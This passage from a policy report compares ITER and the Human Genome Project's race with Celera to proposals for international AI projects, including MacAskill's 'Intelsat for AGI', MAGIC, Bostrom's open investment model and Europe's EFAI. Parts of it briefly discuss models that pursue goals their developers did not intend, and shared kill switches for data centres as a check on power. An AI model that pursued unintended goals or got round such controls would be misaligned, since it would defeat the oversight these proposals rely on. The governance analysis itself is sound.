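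A member can stop paying much more easily than it can leave. In December 2007, two months after the treaty took effect, the US Congress cut its 2008 funding for ITER from the requested $160 million to about $11 million. The United States later missed several annual cash payments. Bigot travelled to Washington to plead for the money, warning Congress that a shortfall by one member would delay all the others. He also asked President Macron to raise it with President Trump. He had few other options, because the treaty has no penalty for late payment. It provides for consultation, mediation and, if both sides agree, arbitration.

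European funding is steadier than American funding because the EU sets its budget for about seven years at a time, while Congress votes every year. Robinson thinks this steadiness and the work done in member countries helped prevent ITER's cancellation. An ITER scientist told him that governments also stay because no member can safely assume that fusion will fail.

As members finish manufacturing their parts, ITER relies more on cash contributions. Its report for 2023 records €541 million received in cash and €82 million in kind. A member that has delivered its parts has already received most of the industrial benefit, but its partners still need its payments to assemble the machine.

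Russia's case is almost the opposite, because its partners would gladly do without it but cannot expel it. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, a White House spokesperson pointed out that the project has no provision for expulsion, as Ambrose reported. When members of the European Parliament asked in 2025 how to end ITER's dependence on Russia, the EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, gave the same answer, according to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*.

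Russia has continued to deliver superconductor, electrical equipment and one of the large ring-shaped magnets, though sanctions have made shipping and paperwork harder. Sanctions had already disrupted the ITER Council in 2014, when it moved a meeting out of Russia because American delegates could not easily travel there (Physics World, *US sanctions on Russia hit ITER council*). Alain Bécoulet, one of ITER's deputy directors-general, said in St Petersburg in December 2026 that the project was impossible without Russia, according to Век's *Россия обеспечивает более 9% стоимости реактора ИТЭР и поставляет уникальные компоненты* (2026). He was speaking at a Russian event, but the reasoning is sound for any member that makes parts nobody else does. In-kind contributions therefore protect an unpopular member, and they also make it harder for a reluctant one to leave.

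Britain left ITER at almost no cost. It had never signed the treaty itself but belonged through Euratom, the European nuclear energy community, so the withdrawal rules did not apply when it left Euratom after Brexit. Euratom's share stayed the same. ITER still honours existing contracts with British companies but signs no new ones. In 2023 Britain chose to spend the money on its own fusion programme instead of returning. Switzerland, which had dropped out after 2020, rejoined through the European agency in January 2026.

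### Will someone else finish first?

ITER is so large because it was designed around the magnets of the 1990s. Newer superconductors can produce much stronger fields, so a smaller machine can hold a plasma just as well. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology spinoff, is using them in a tokamak called SPARC near Boston and has aimed to get more fusion power out than heating power in by 2027. China plans to complete a tokamak called BEST, also designed to burn tritium, around the same time. If either succeeds on schedule, it would reach ITER's best-known goal more than ten years before ITER does, even though fusion has advanced far more slowly than AI.

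ITER's members are making similar plans. China wants commercial fusion power by 2050, and its state fusion company signed a cooperation agreement with ITER in September 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *China sets out fusion progress, collaboration opportunities* (2026). France announced a ten-year fusion strategy in November, during a ministerial visit to the ITER site. The European Commission followed on 2 December with a plan to have the rules, finance and industry for commercial fusion plants in place by 2034, the year ITER is due to begin research. Outside the project, Britain is seeking contractors for £138 million of work on STEP, its planned power plant, according to nuclear-news' *Tenders opened for nuclear fusion programme* (2026). The ITER treaty lets members pursue their own programmes and was written on the assumption that they would use what they learn.

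ITER has no experimental results yet, but its rivals do use its earlier work. To predict how well SPARC would hold heat, its designers used a formula that ITER's design teams had fitted to data from tokamaks around the world. Other reactor builders can also hire the companies that gained skills and factories by making ITER's parts.

ITER has also begun helping private companies directly. The Council asked for this in November 2023, and about 350 people attended a first workshop the following May. Becoulet says the help since then has included a design handbook, a system for requesting documents, talks with ITER's experts and open-source software. This help has legal limits, because the Council must agree unanimously on the rules for licensing the project's inventions to companies from non-member countries.

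ITER's members may benefit as much from its regulatory work as from its engineering. In June 2026 the Council welcomed the French regulator's decision to exempt the vacuum vessel from rules written for ordinary pressure equipment, and ITER (2026) expects the exemption to help set suitable standards for future tokamaks.

If SPARC or BEST succeeds, ITER will lose its claim to be first but keep some of its scientific value. SPARC's designers planned for bursts of about ten seconds, while ITER should sustain its plasma for several minutes. ITER will also test ways of making tritium inside the reactor, which any commercial plant will have to do because tritium is very rare in nature. Whether those experiments will still be worth their cost in 2039 depends on how much researchers have learned by then from the smaller machines and the national programmes.

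## How did the public genome project keep the sequence free when a company raced it?

Unlike ITER, whose members signed a treaty that makes leaving expensive, the Human Genome Project had no treaty, so its leaders could not fine a partner, outvote it or take it to arbitration. Each laboratory answered to its funders, but two of them, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, paid for about 90 per cent of the human sequencing. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018), a history based on interviews and meeting records, shows how they used that influence.

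The American plan of 1990 budgeted about $200 million a year for fifteen years, with the sequence due in 2005. Researchers spent the early years mapping the chromosomes and sequencing smaller organisms, and 99 per cent of the human genome had not been sequenced at the start of 1996. Under a 1992 rule, American-funded laboratories had six months to release their data.

### A habit from worm research

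The pressure for faster release came from biologists who studied the worm *C. elegans*. John Sulston in England and Robert Waterston in St Louis led the sequencing of its genome and shared their data with other worm researchers long before publishing. In the early 1990s an American entrepreneur, Frederick Bourke, proposed that they sequence the human genome for a private company. James Watson, the first head of the NIH genome programme, urged the Wellcome Trust to fund Sulston instead, and the Trust helped set up the Sanger Centre near Cambridge for his work.

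In February 1996 the Trust invited about fifty scientists and officials to a hotel in Bermuda. Sulston wrote a proposal on a whiteboard, and the participants approved it by a show of hands. Under the resulting Bermuda Principles, large laboratories would post every assembled stretch of human sequence longer than 1,000 letters on their websites, preferably each day, and send finished sequence to the public databases immediately. Project leaders later described this as a 24-hour rule.

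Daily release let laboratories check each other's work and avoid sequencing the same region twice. It also made it harder to patent genes whose function nobody knew, because an inventor cannot patent what is already public. And it made the big laboratories' privileged funding easier to defend, since small laboratories could use the data as soon as the big ones could.

A year later the participants limited the share of the genome a laboratory could reserve for its future work to about three times the amount of sequence it had released in the previous year. Elbert Branscomb, who ran the US Department of Energy's sequencing institute, remembered the meetings as "punishment by public humiliation" for those who fell behind.

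Some of the best sequencers disliked the rule. Maynard Olson of the University of Washington boycotted the Bermuda meeting, although he favoured open data and had no wish to patent sequences. He thought scientists needed more than a day to find out whether a machine was working properly. Craig Venter and Mark Adams, who worked at a non-profit laboratory in Maryland, objected in *Science* to imposing nightly release on every centre. Sulston answered that the nightly data were a draft, which people could ignore if they preferred to wait. Many laboratories released data more slowly than the rule demanded, and in 1997 some still did so only every three months.

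### Bringing other governments into line

The NIH could not simply ban patents, because the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets American universities patent what they discover with federal money. Francis Collins, who had succeeded Watson, made rapid release a condition of sequencing grants in April 1996, and the NIH warned that it would watch for attempts to patent large blocks of sequence.

Other countries had more to lose from overnight release. American inventors could file a patent up to a year after publication, but European law had no such grace period. The release could therefore prevent a European researcher from patenting a gene even after working out what it did.

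Germany's research ministry wanted its genome programme to help German industry, so it let laboratories keep their data confidential for up to six months and then gave eight drug and chemical companies three months of privileged access. In March 1997 Collins and Aristides Patrinos, who headed the Energy Department's genome work, wrote to the ministry that Germany would not really be taking part in the Human Genome Project if it kept these restrictions. André Rosenthal, who led the German sequencing effort, threatened to turn down a grant of about $12 million unless he could publish at once. By early 1998 the ministry had exempted his consortium from the restrictions. The ministry said much later that it could not trace any patent to the privileged access.

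Japan's science agency checked finished sequence before releasing it, so data could take six months to appear. Collins, Patrinos and the Wellcome Trust sent a stern letter in March 1998. A new Japanese programme that October followed the Principles, though the government never formally adopted them. France's national centre released its own human sequence daily but could not promise the same for work with outside partners. China joined in 1999 on condition that its funders accepted daily release.

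The threat of exclusion worked because the large centres could have sequenced a departing country's share themselves, soon duplicating any data it held back. An excluded country could still have downloaded the sequence for free, but its scientists would have lost their part in the most prominent project in biology. The threat would not have deterred a competitor that did not want to take part.

### Celera's plan

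In May 1998 Venter announced a company, later named Celera Genomics, that would sequence the human genome within three years. Its backer was Perkin-Elmer, whose Applied Biosystems division made the leading sequencing machines and had a much faster model ready.

Celera also planned to use a quicker method. Sequencing machines could read only several hundred letters at a time, so scientists had to break DNA into fragments, read them and use the overlaps to work out their order. This is difficult because much of the genome is repetitive, so fragments from different places can look the same. The public laboratories first divided the genome into pieces of roughly 150,000 letters, worked out where each belonged and then broke up one piece at a time, so that a mistake would affect only a small region. Celera skipped the mapping, broke up the whole genome at once and relied on computers to reassemble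 it. Venter had used this "whole-genome shotgun" method on a bacterium in 1995, but the human genome was more than a thousand times larger.

Celera planned to sell subscriptions to its database and patent a limited number of genes that looked useful for making drugs. It promised to publish its sequence every three months. According to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*, Venter told critics that a company did not have to release anything, and that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never". Celera never made the quarterly releases.

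Venter also suggested that the public laboratories leave the human genome to him and sequence the mouse, which most of their leaders disliked. In June 1998 a committee of the House of Representatives asked whether taxpayers should keep paying for a project that a company was offering to do. Collins replied that only the public effort was committed to closing the gaps in the sequence, and that Celera's owners could change their minds about giving data away. Although Olson disliked nightly release, he testified that Celera's method would leave too many gaps. Olson later recalled that Vernon Ehlers, a congressman with a doctorate in physics, wanted both projects to continue so that he could see how the competition turned out.

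Both the public project and the company continued sequencing. Jones and colleagues argue that the public leaders exaggerated the contrast between the two sides, since they had adopted daily data release largely for practical reasons and their own laboratories also produced gene patents. Drawing that contrast still helped to save the public project's funding.

The Wellcome Trust increased its support, and in 1999 the project concentrated its work in five large centres, four of them American. The project moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003 and decided to produce a rough draft by 2001. The centres also bought the new machines from Celera's backer, which was supplying Celera too.

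### Failed talks and a truce

Patrinos considered a partnership between the Energy Department and Celera in 1998, but the idea collapsed when the Wellcome Trust found out. Wider talks in December 1999 failed because Celera wanted exclusive commercial rights to the combined data for up to five years, much longer than the public project would accept. The Trust made the disagreement public in March 2000.

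On 14 March 2000 President Clinton and Prime Minister Blair jointly called for free access to the raw human sequence. Their statement did not oppose patents on genes with known uses, but Clinton's advisers had foreseen that people might misread it, and the White House press secretary then did. Investors sold biotechnology shares, and the sector's NASDAQ index had its second-largest one-day fall up to then. Celera lost about a fifth of its value.

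Patrinos then negotiated a truce. On 26 June Collins and Venter joined Clinton at the White House to announce a first survey of the genome. The announcement was premature for both sides. In May the public laboratories had reported a draft of 85 per cent of the sequence, and scientists were still arguing over whether Celera's method could work on a genome that large (Strivens, 2000, *Life Will Never Be the Same*).

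The rival papers appeared a day apart in February 2001, the public one in *Nature* and Celera's in *Science*. *Science* let Celera keep its data on its own website instead of putting it in a public database. Academics could use the data for research and publish their findings, but nobody could redistribute it, and commercial users needed a licence.

### Was Celera's genome really Celera's?

Celera took nine months to read 27 million fragments, enough to cover the genome about 5.1 times. Because fragments fall at random, some letters appear in many of them and others in none. In the simplest statistical model, the share of letters missed is e^(−c), where c is the average number of times each letter is read. This is 0.6 per cent, or about 18 million letters, at 5.1-fold coverage, and about 1 million letters at eightfold coverage.

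Celera reached eightfold coverage by downloading the public sequence, cutting it into 550-letter fragments and combining these with its own. In 2002 Waterston, Sulston and Eric Lander, who led the largest American centre, argued that this had hardly broken up the public sequence, because the fragments overlapped evenly and a computer could easily rejoin them. Truly random fragments with twofold coverage would have missed about 14 per cent of the letters. They also complained that Celera had used public data to sort fragments by region for its preferred version of the genome. They concluded that Celera had neither produced an independent genome nor shown that its method worked on humans.

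Celera's scientists replied that cutting up the public sequence had discarded the order the public laboratories had given it. They said they had used the public data to fill gaps and had worked out the order from their own data. Celera had read both ends of longer pieces of DNA of known length, which showed roughly how far apart two fragments should be.

Istrail and colleagues produced better evidence in 2004, when they described a version of the genome that Celera had assembled in 2001 from its own fragments alone. About 97 per cent of it matched the order and direction of the nearly finished public sequence, though the public draft had handled repeated stretches better. Celera's method therefore worked on the human genome, but the version it published in 2001 relied substantially on the public project's data.

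Open release thus helped Celera directly, and the public laboratories got nothing comparable back because Celera's terms stopped them from adding its data to theirs. Open release also shortened the life of Celera's product, since the company could charge only for sequence not yet in the public databases or for better search tools.

The public sequencers also worried that others would use their unpublished data to publish first. Participants at a 2003 meeting in Fort Lauderdale asked users to acknowledge the data's producers clearly, but relied on good manners and peer pressure to enforce this.

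### What two years of restrictions cost

Celera's draft included 1,682 genes, about 6 per cent of the total, that the public laboratories had not yet sequenced. The laboratories sequenced them all in 2002 or 2003, as everyone had expected. Drug companies still paid Celera between $5 million and $15 million a year for its database, although Venter said they knew "damn well" that the same data would be free within two years.

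Williams (2013) used these genes in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* to test whether temporary restrictions do lasting harm. Her simplest comparison was with other genes sequenced in 2001. By 2009, an average of 1.2 published papers had connected each Celera gene to human traits or diseases, compared with 2.1 for the others. About 3 per cent of Celera's genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 per cent of the others.

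This comparison could mislead because the public laboratories had started with genes that doctors already thought important. Williams therefore followed each Celera gene over time and found that research on it increased in the year it became free and stayed higher. She also compared the 1,047 genes that the public laboratories sequenced in 2002 with the 635 they sequenced in 2003. Earlier interest in a gene did not predict which group it fell into, so the extra year of restriction was close to random. Both groups soon had similar numbers of new papers per year, but the genes freed later stayed about a year behind in known links to traits.

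Williams concluded from all these methods that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development on the affected genes by roughly 20 to 30 per cent. A company with an idea for a test could in theory have bought a licence, but companies often negotiated only after they had paid for the research, when they were in a weak position to refuse Celera's terms.

Gene patents seem to have done less harm. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, linked the gene sequences in US patent applications to later research and commercial investment. They compared genes in successful and unsuccessful applications, and also used the fact that some patent examiners approve far more applications than others, so whether an application succeeds depends partly on luck. They found that, on average, patents had no important effect on later work.

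The two findings are compatible. A patent publishes the sequence it covers, and researchers can often ignore a patent that nobody enforces against them, whereas Celera made users accept a contract before they saw the data. Limits on access may therefore matter more than ownership, though neither study tested this directly. An average can also hide serious cases. *The commercial roots of the genomic commons* (Sturdy, 2025) describes how Myriad Genetics ordered clinics and researchers to stop working with two genes linked to breast cancer. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that isolated genes could not be patented.

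### Drug companies that paid for free data

Some of the largest drug companies wanted the sequence to be free. In the early 1990s small biotechnology companies applied for patents on tens of thousands of gene fragments, mostly without knowing what the genes did. SmithKline Beecham paid $125 million for exclusive access to one such collection. In 1994 Merck instead gave an initial $10 million to Waterston's laboratory and others, which published gene fragments within 48 hours of producing them. By August 1995 Waterston had released about 163,000 sequences.

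Sturdy considers Merck's generosity defensive. Large drug companies feared having to get permission from many small ones before they could develop a medicine, and publishing the gene fragments made them harder to patent.

The same fear led to the clearest hybrid of public and private work in the genome story. People's DNA differs at millions of single positions, known as SNPs (single nucleotide polymorphisms), which help researchers find the genes behind diseases. In 1997 Abbott Laboratories announced it would invest up to $45 million with a French company to build private SNP databases and patent the useful variants. That September an NIH advisory council, whose members included the designer of Merck's project, called for a public SNP collection.

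The SNP Consortium started work in 1999. Thirteen drug and technology companies eventually joined, and the Wellcome Trust contributed $14 million. The members paid academic laboratories, including some of the genome project's own centres, to find the variants, and they got the results at the same time as everyone else. The consortium also filed patent applications it did not intend to pursue, to have dated proof if somebody else claimed the same variants. It aimed to find 300,000 SNPs in two years. *Openness as infrastructure* reports that it had released 1.4 million by the end of 2001 and eventually reached 1.8 million, for just over $50 million, most of it from companies.

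Any of these companies could have let the others pay and still used the results. They joined because it cost much less than a private database and because they made their money from drugs. All of them needed SNPs as a tool and none expected to sell them, whereas a frontier AI model is the product. The companies also had the money and laboratories to turn free data into drugs, so they probably gained more from it than most users.

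### Did the race help?

The public project finished in April 2003, two years ahead of its original date. Sulston and Waterston had argued in the mid-1990s that laboratories could finish before 2005 with only gradual improvements to their methods, and faster machines were coming anyway, so Celera may deserve less credit for the early finish than many observers gave it. Celera's influence is clearest on the draft, which the public side announced as a goal only after Celera appeared. If Celera's entry brought the draft to scientists even a year earlier, they gained earlier access to nearly every gene, whereas Celera's restrictions affected 6 per cent of genes. Williams did not measure that gain, so her study cannot show whether Celera's entry was good or bad overall.

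The NIH's genome institute later estimated that the public project's draft sequence cost about $300 million worldwide. That is about the same as Celera's, and Celera had the public data to help it. Cost comparisons usually favor Celera because they count the public project's whole budget. *Challenges, Solutions, and Quality Metrics of Personal Genome Assembly* puts that budget at $3 billion, about ten times the usual estimate for Celera, but it also covered fifteen years of mapping, new technology, ethical research and work on other organisms.

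The race lowered the quality of the first result. The public laboratories had planned a nearly perfect sequence but instead published a draft with many gaps that covered about 94 per cent of the genome. Phillippy, Schatz and Pop (2008) note in *Genome assembly forensics* that neither side's 2001 draft was entirely accurate.

The public laboratories corrected most of this over the next two years. A check reported in 2004 found one wrong letter per 73,000 in the finished sequence, well within the project's limit of one in 10,000, although larger errors in arrangement remained. Celera had stopped sequencing in 2001 and had little commercial reason to close the last gaps. The most repetitive regions remained unsequenced until Nurk, Koren and colleagues (2022) published *The complete sequence of a human genome*.

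## What joint AI projects have been proposed or started?

Celera could race the public laboratories because no law or treaty reserved the human genome for them. Most people who have designed a joint AI project see that kind of race as the main danger, so they would ban frontier training outside the project or make it very difficult. No government has adopted such a plan, but some have started more modest ventures. The only large one that aims to build new models is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI).

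### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill wrote the most detailed design, which he calls "Intelsat for AGI" and which Forethought published in January 2026. It would have nine founding members. Five (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence with one another. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) have companies that the chip industry depends on. Other countries could buy in later, as could companies worth more than $1 trillion, but only countries would vote.

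MacAskill expects the project to come about in roughly this order:

1. A few democracies agree among themselves on what to ask of the United States, as the Europeans did before the Intelsat talks.
2. The nine founders sign an interim treaty, which they must replace within five years of the arrival of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner.
3. Members stop training frontier models outside the project, which hires one or more existing developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.
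4. The project pays for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt.

The last step would bring AGI sooner. MacAskill accepts this because he wants the project to be far enough ahead that it can stop for months at a time when its models become dangerous. He also thinks governments must start soon. He expects the largest training run to cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade if spending keeps growing, and doubts that politicians would then approve one ten times larger. Governments could make the early runs easier by promising to buy chips years in advance and by commissioning power plants.

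The partners would have a say on only a few questions, including the goals and rules that developers train the models to follow, the release of model weights, and whether to deploy a model. The United States would hold a bare majority of the votes and decide almost everything else. Forethought argues that this arrangement would secure most of the benefits of an international project while being easier for the United States to accept and less likely to be slowed by bureaucracy.

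Intelsat could only advise a member not to set up a rival system, whereas MacAskill's project would cut off all AI-related trade with countries that kept training their own frontier models. Countries that stopped would be "in good standing". They could trade in AI products and would get cheap access to the project's models over the internet, without the weights. The members would promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. Chips would give the project leverage, as American rockets did for Intelsat in the 1970s, and that leverage would weaken in the same way if other countries learned to make their own chips.

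MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, hoping that China might then join. He does not propose China as a founder either, because he assumes the United States would refuse. Leaving Taiwan out weakens the partners' strongest threat, which is to withhold the supplies that American AI companies need. The most important supplier is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips. The Netherlands could still withhold the machines that print these chips.

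He lists other threats, such as barring citizens from working on American projects, closing markets to American AI and building an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft maker that broke into an American-dominated industry. He admits that many of these look unlikely today, but he thinks governments would behave very differently if they believed AGI was close. He also thinks the threats would not need to be very credible, because the plan would require so little of the United States.

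The scope of the ban is less settled than the rest of the proposal. In MacAskill's summary, it covers all frontier training outside the project, but his detailed terms refer to models for AI research and development, which could speed up their own improvement. A companion note in the series argues for limiting only the most dangerous abilities, above all AI research and development, and encouraging useful ones such as forecasting. The note leaves open whether this is technically possible. It would be hard with today's methods, because a model that writes excellent software can also help build the next model. Forethought describes the whole series as work in progress and does not plan to continue this line of research for now.

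### Three other designs

Haydn Belfield, a British researcher on AI policy, proposed a similar coalition in 2025, with more regulation around it. Each country would set its own rules for large training runs at home. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would certify these rules, and countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. The United States and its allies would carry out frontier training together, in partnership with private companies. Belfield's plan is easier to adopt in parts than MacAskill's because its chip controls could operate without the joint project. MacAskill's ban depends on the project, because countries would have little reason to give up their own models without access to a better one.

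Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went further in October 2023 by proposing MAGIC, the Multinational AGI Consortium. It would be the only place in the world where advanced general-purpose AI could be developed, because its member states would prohibit that work everywhere else. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, could still be developed elsewhere. The proposal deliberately set aside how to win political support for the ban, and no government took up the idea. MAGIC resembles the Baruch Plan of 1946 more than it resembles any of the four ventures. The Soviet Union rejected that plan because it would have had to give up its own bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. Miotti later led ControlAI, a campaign group whose 2024 plan combined a joint laboratory with a twenty-year ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than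 people.

The oldest of these designs, the Frontier AI Collaborative, was meant to give countries access to advanced AI they could not afford. Lewis Ho and ten colleagues, including Brundage, described it in a July 2023 survey of possible international institutions. Governments and companies would jointly develop or buy the technology and distribute it, much as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, distributes vaccines. Ho's group worried that this would also spread dangerous uses of AI, and that many poor countries lacked the internet connections and skills to benefit. Nobody has built the Collaborative. The group also proposed an expert commission to establish the facts about advanced AI, and the UN General Assembly created a similar body, an independent scientific panel, in August 2025.

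| Proposal | Who would belong | What would happen to rival developers |
|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI (2026) | Nine democracies, then others | Members stop; other countries stop or lose AI trade |
| Belfield's partnership (2025) | The United States and its allies | They follow national rules; countries without such rules get no advanced chips |
| MAGIC (2023) | Any state that signs | Member states ban them |
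| Frontier AI Collaborative (2023) | Governments and companies | They carry on, and may take part |

### Several things called "CERN for AI"

European politicians and researchers more often ask for a "CERN for AI" . They use the phrase for at least four different things:

- A laboratory for AI that people can trust. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* takes this view, but copies its organisation from ARPA, the American defence research agency, which gives its programme managers unusual freedom to choose and fund risky projects.
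- Shared resources for scientists in every field who want to use AI. The European Commission's science advisers proposed a "CERN for AI in Science" in March 2024, according to Renda (2024), in *Towards a European Large Scale Initiative on Artificial Intelligence*. He treats it as one of several competing plans, alongside an "AI moonshot" that a network of European laboratories had long wanted.
- Very large public data centres. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, compared her plan for AI "gigafactories" to CERN in February 2025, when she announced €20 billion for them.
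- A single secure laboratory, perhaps with a monopoly, where governments would do the most dangerous AI research together. MAGIC is an example.

CERN itself is a good model for the first two. Twelve European countries founded it in 1954, each member has one vote on its council, and its convention requires it to publish its results and stay out of military work. A laboratory with a monopoly on AGI would have to do nearly the opposite and keep its most important product secret. The comparison may help win support for such a laboratory, but it is little help in deciding how to run one.

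The Commission has started on the second version. In late 2025 it launched RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, with €107 million. Semafor's *Europe funds AI science institute to close gap with US and China* describes RAISE as a digital hub where companies and countries can find computing power, data, talent and money. RAISE therefore supports other people's research and does not build frontier models.

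### Would one project concentrate too much power?

The strongest objection to MacAskill's plan, MAGIC and Belfield's partnership is that they would put the most powerful technology in the world under one management. When several companies build frontier models, customers can switch, employees can move to a competitor, and a government that distrusts one developer can use another. A single project would remove these checks. Its staff would also lose the power to stop it by refusing to cooperate once AI could do most of their work. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, two of MacAskill's colleagues at Forethought, concluded in 2024 that merging Western AGI efforts would probably be a mistake, mainly because of this concentration of power. They thought the effects on security and on the race with China could be good or bad.

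MacAskill shares the worry but argues that a coalition would have more checks than the alternative, an American government project, because its members distrust one another. He also thinks few democratic leaders want to become dictators, so the typical leader in a group is less likely to want this than a single leader chosen at random.

If each of nine leaders independently has a 10 per cent chance of wanting to seize power, one country acting alone carries a 10 per cent risk, while the chance that five or more of the nine want to do so is less than 0.1 per cent. A majority vote protects against this only if the leaders have roughly equal votes. In MacAskill's plan the United States has a majority on ordinary questions, so the risk there stays at 10 per cent, and the group reduces it only on the few decisions that need the partners' consent. He adds technical safeguards, including shared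 kill switches for the data centres, in case Washington ignores the votes.

His reply is weaker against regulated private companies, which already divide power among themselves. Here he relies mostly on the argument that a monopoly would have more time to deal with models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. The genome race partly supports this, since both sides rushed out incomplete drafts once they were competing. But having a rival also helped, because the public laboratories examined Celera's methods closely and exposed how much it had relied on their data, which no one inside Celera had much reason to do. ITER's members committed to 1990s magnets, while private companies and China's national programme pursued smaller machines with newer magnets.

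Whether developers should merge therefore depends largely on how fast AI is expected to improve. If progress stays gradual, several developers can keep roughly level, and merging them would destroy a useful balance. If AI begins to improve itself so quickly that one developer pulls far ahead, the balance will disappear anyway, and MacAskill's question of who should control the winner becomes the important one. He thinks American leaders are more likely to compare AI to electricity than to expect such rapid self-improvement, which makes his project less likely to happen.

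### Companies with foreign shareholders

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under government safety rules and sell shares worldwide, including to rival states. He regards today's situation as a rough version of this model. He offers it for comparison with other models and says he is not strongly convinced of it.

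In Bostrom's fullest example, a single American "AGI Corp" lists its shares on the stock market. It might reserve shares with far more votes than others for citizens of countries that accept common safety rules. No country could hold more than a set limit, perhaps 20 per cent. Governments could help the company take the lead by subsidising it and letting it buy competitors. Bostrom also describes a version with several companies and takes no position on which is better. The single company would raise the same worry about concentrated power as a government project, though its owners would be different.

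The model's main advantage is that most of it already exists. Investors and courts understand property rights, whereas a new international body would have to establish its rules while the technology was changing fast. Foreign investors would also have a reason to protect the company instead of attacking or racing it. Bostrom doubts that an international organisation could move quickly enough, or keep secrets if it drew its staff from nearly 200 countries.

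Bostrom also argues that share ownership would be fairer than it sounds. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. If a fraction *p* of the world's people share something equally and everyone else has none, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so an American government project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake. Bostrom estimates that worldwide share ownership is slightly less unequal, at 0.90 to 0.92.

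That advantage is over a purely national project. The nine founding countries of Intelsat for AGI have about 9 per cent of the world's people, and giving each of their citizens an equal stake would score about 0.91, the same as the stock market. MacAskill does not propose equal stakes, but he reserves some equity for countries outside the project. Bostrom's model would reach investors in more countries, but mainly the rich in each.

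The host government is a greater difficulty, because it could nationalise the company, tax away its profits or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom proposes to deter this by having governments make public pledges, preferably in treaties, and by putting some of the company's data centres abroad, where other countries could seize them in return. Intelsat's history suggests that a government can also control a company without owning it. American officials expected to tell COMSAT how to vote, even though it had private shareholders. A company can also become too independent of its public obligations. Four decades later, the privatised Intelsat resisted paying for the treaty body that supervised it.

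### A network instead of an institution

Konstantinos Komaitis, an internet policy specialist, argued in October 2026 for governing AI through a network of bodies like the one that runs the internet, instead of through one institution. For the internet, engineers agree on technical standards in one set of bodies, while ICANN and the regional registries manage names and addresses. Each can make mistakes without bringing down the others, and a state would have to capture many of them at once to take control.

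This addresses the objection about concentrated power better than any of the joint projects do. It also suits some of AI's problems well. Developers and governments could gain from common safety tests, accident reporting procedures and methods of identifying AI-generated material, all of which become more useful as more people adopt them.

The difficulty is developers who gain by staying out. A country that altered its copy of the internet's root file would mostly harm its own users, which keeps countries in the system without enforcement. A developer that ignored a shared safety standard would harm other people and might get ahead of its competitors. A network could publicize this, but somebody with power over chips, markets or data centres would have to stop it. Komaitis's approach and a project such as MacAskill's therefore address different parts of the problem, and a government could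 support both.

### The European Future AI Initiative

Bostrom wrote in 2025 that no international organisation ran a frontier AI effort. Europe is now trying to create one. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched EFAI with the European Commission in Paris on 2 December 2026. The Élysée's official English statement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), describes EFAI as an open, non-profit research laboratory for projects that are too long-term for venture capital and need too much computing power for universities.

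EFAI seems to be an earlier plan under a new name. CFG wrote about a "European Frontier AI Initiative" that France, Germany and the Commission were to launch in the first quarter of 2026. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* that its funding, location and leadership were undecided in February 2026. It has the same initials, non-profit form and main sponsors as EFAI. If it is the same project, it launched at least eight months late, but with seven countries instead of two. That is still very quick compared with ITER, which took 21 years to get from a lunch in Moscow to a treaty.

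The partners have made promises of different kinds.

| Who | What | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Private founders, including Schwarz Digits and AMD | €800 million over five years | An initial commitment |
| The seven countries | 100 million GPU hours a year for five years | Planned |
| European Commission | Faster approval of the legal body and of matching support | Promised |

The statement gives a total of more than €1 billion for the first stage. Schwarz Digits is the technology arm of the German group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl, and AMD is an American chip designer. The private pledge works out at €160 million a year. Public funding is less certain because, as Paperjam's *IA*, a report from Luxembourg, notes, the countries have not yet set how much each will contribute.

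A GPU hour is one AI chip working for one hour, so 100 million GPU hours a year would keep about 11,400 chips running continuously. Meta used about 31 million GPU hours for the final training of its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. EFAI could in principle do three runs of that size a year, though laboratories use much of their computing power for experiments that never become a finished model.

The allowance is also about half of what JUPITER, Germany's largest supercomputer, could supply with its roughly 24,000 AI chips if it were used for nothing else. Governments will have to take that time from scientists who already use the machines, or buy more. At an illustrative price of €2 an hour, the five-year total would be worth €1 billion, more than the private partners have pledged in cash.

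Computing time is an in-kind contribution, like the magnets and steel that ITER's members supply, and is similarly hard to value. A new chip can do several times as much work in an hour as an old one. If the countries count every hour equally, each has a reason to offer its oldest machines. ITER solved its valuation problem by fixing every part's value in advance, but a chip loses value much faster than a magnet.

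EFAI will build models, though perhaps not ones that compete directly with today's leading chatbots. The official statement places its goals beyond large language models, the systems that learn mainly from text. Bertuzzi listed four early priorities for the February version of the plan:

- reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying things and receiving scores
- agentic AI, which carries out long tasks by itself
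- physical AI, for robots and other machines
- world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change.

The laboratory would pursue early research, and new companies would turn the results into products. This arrangement is closer to CERN or the genome project than to Intelsat, which sold a service from the start.

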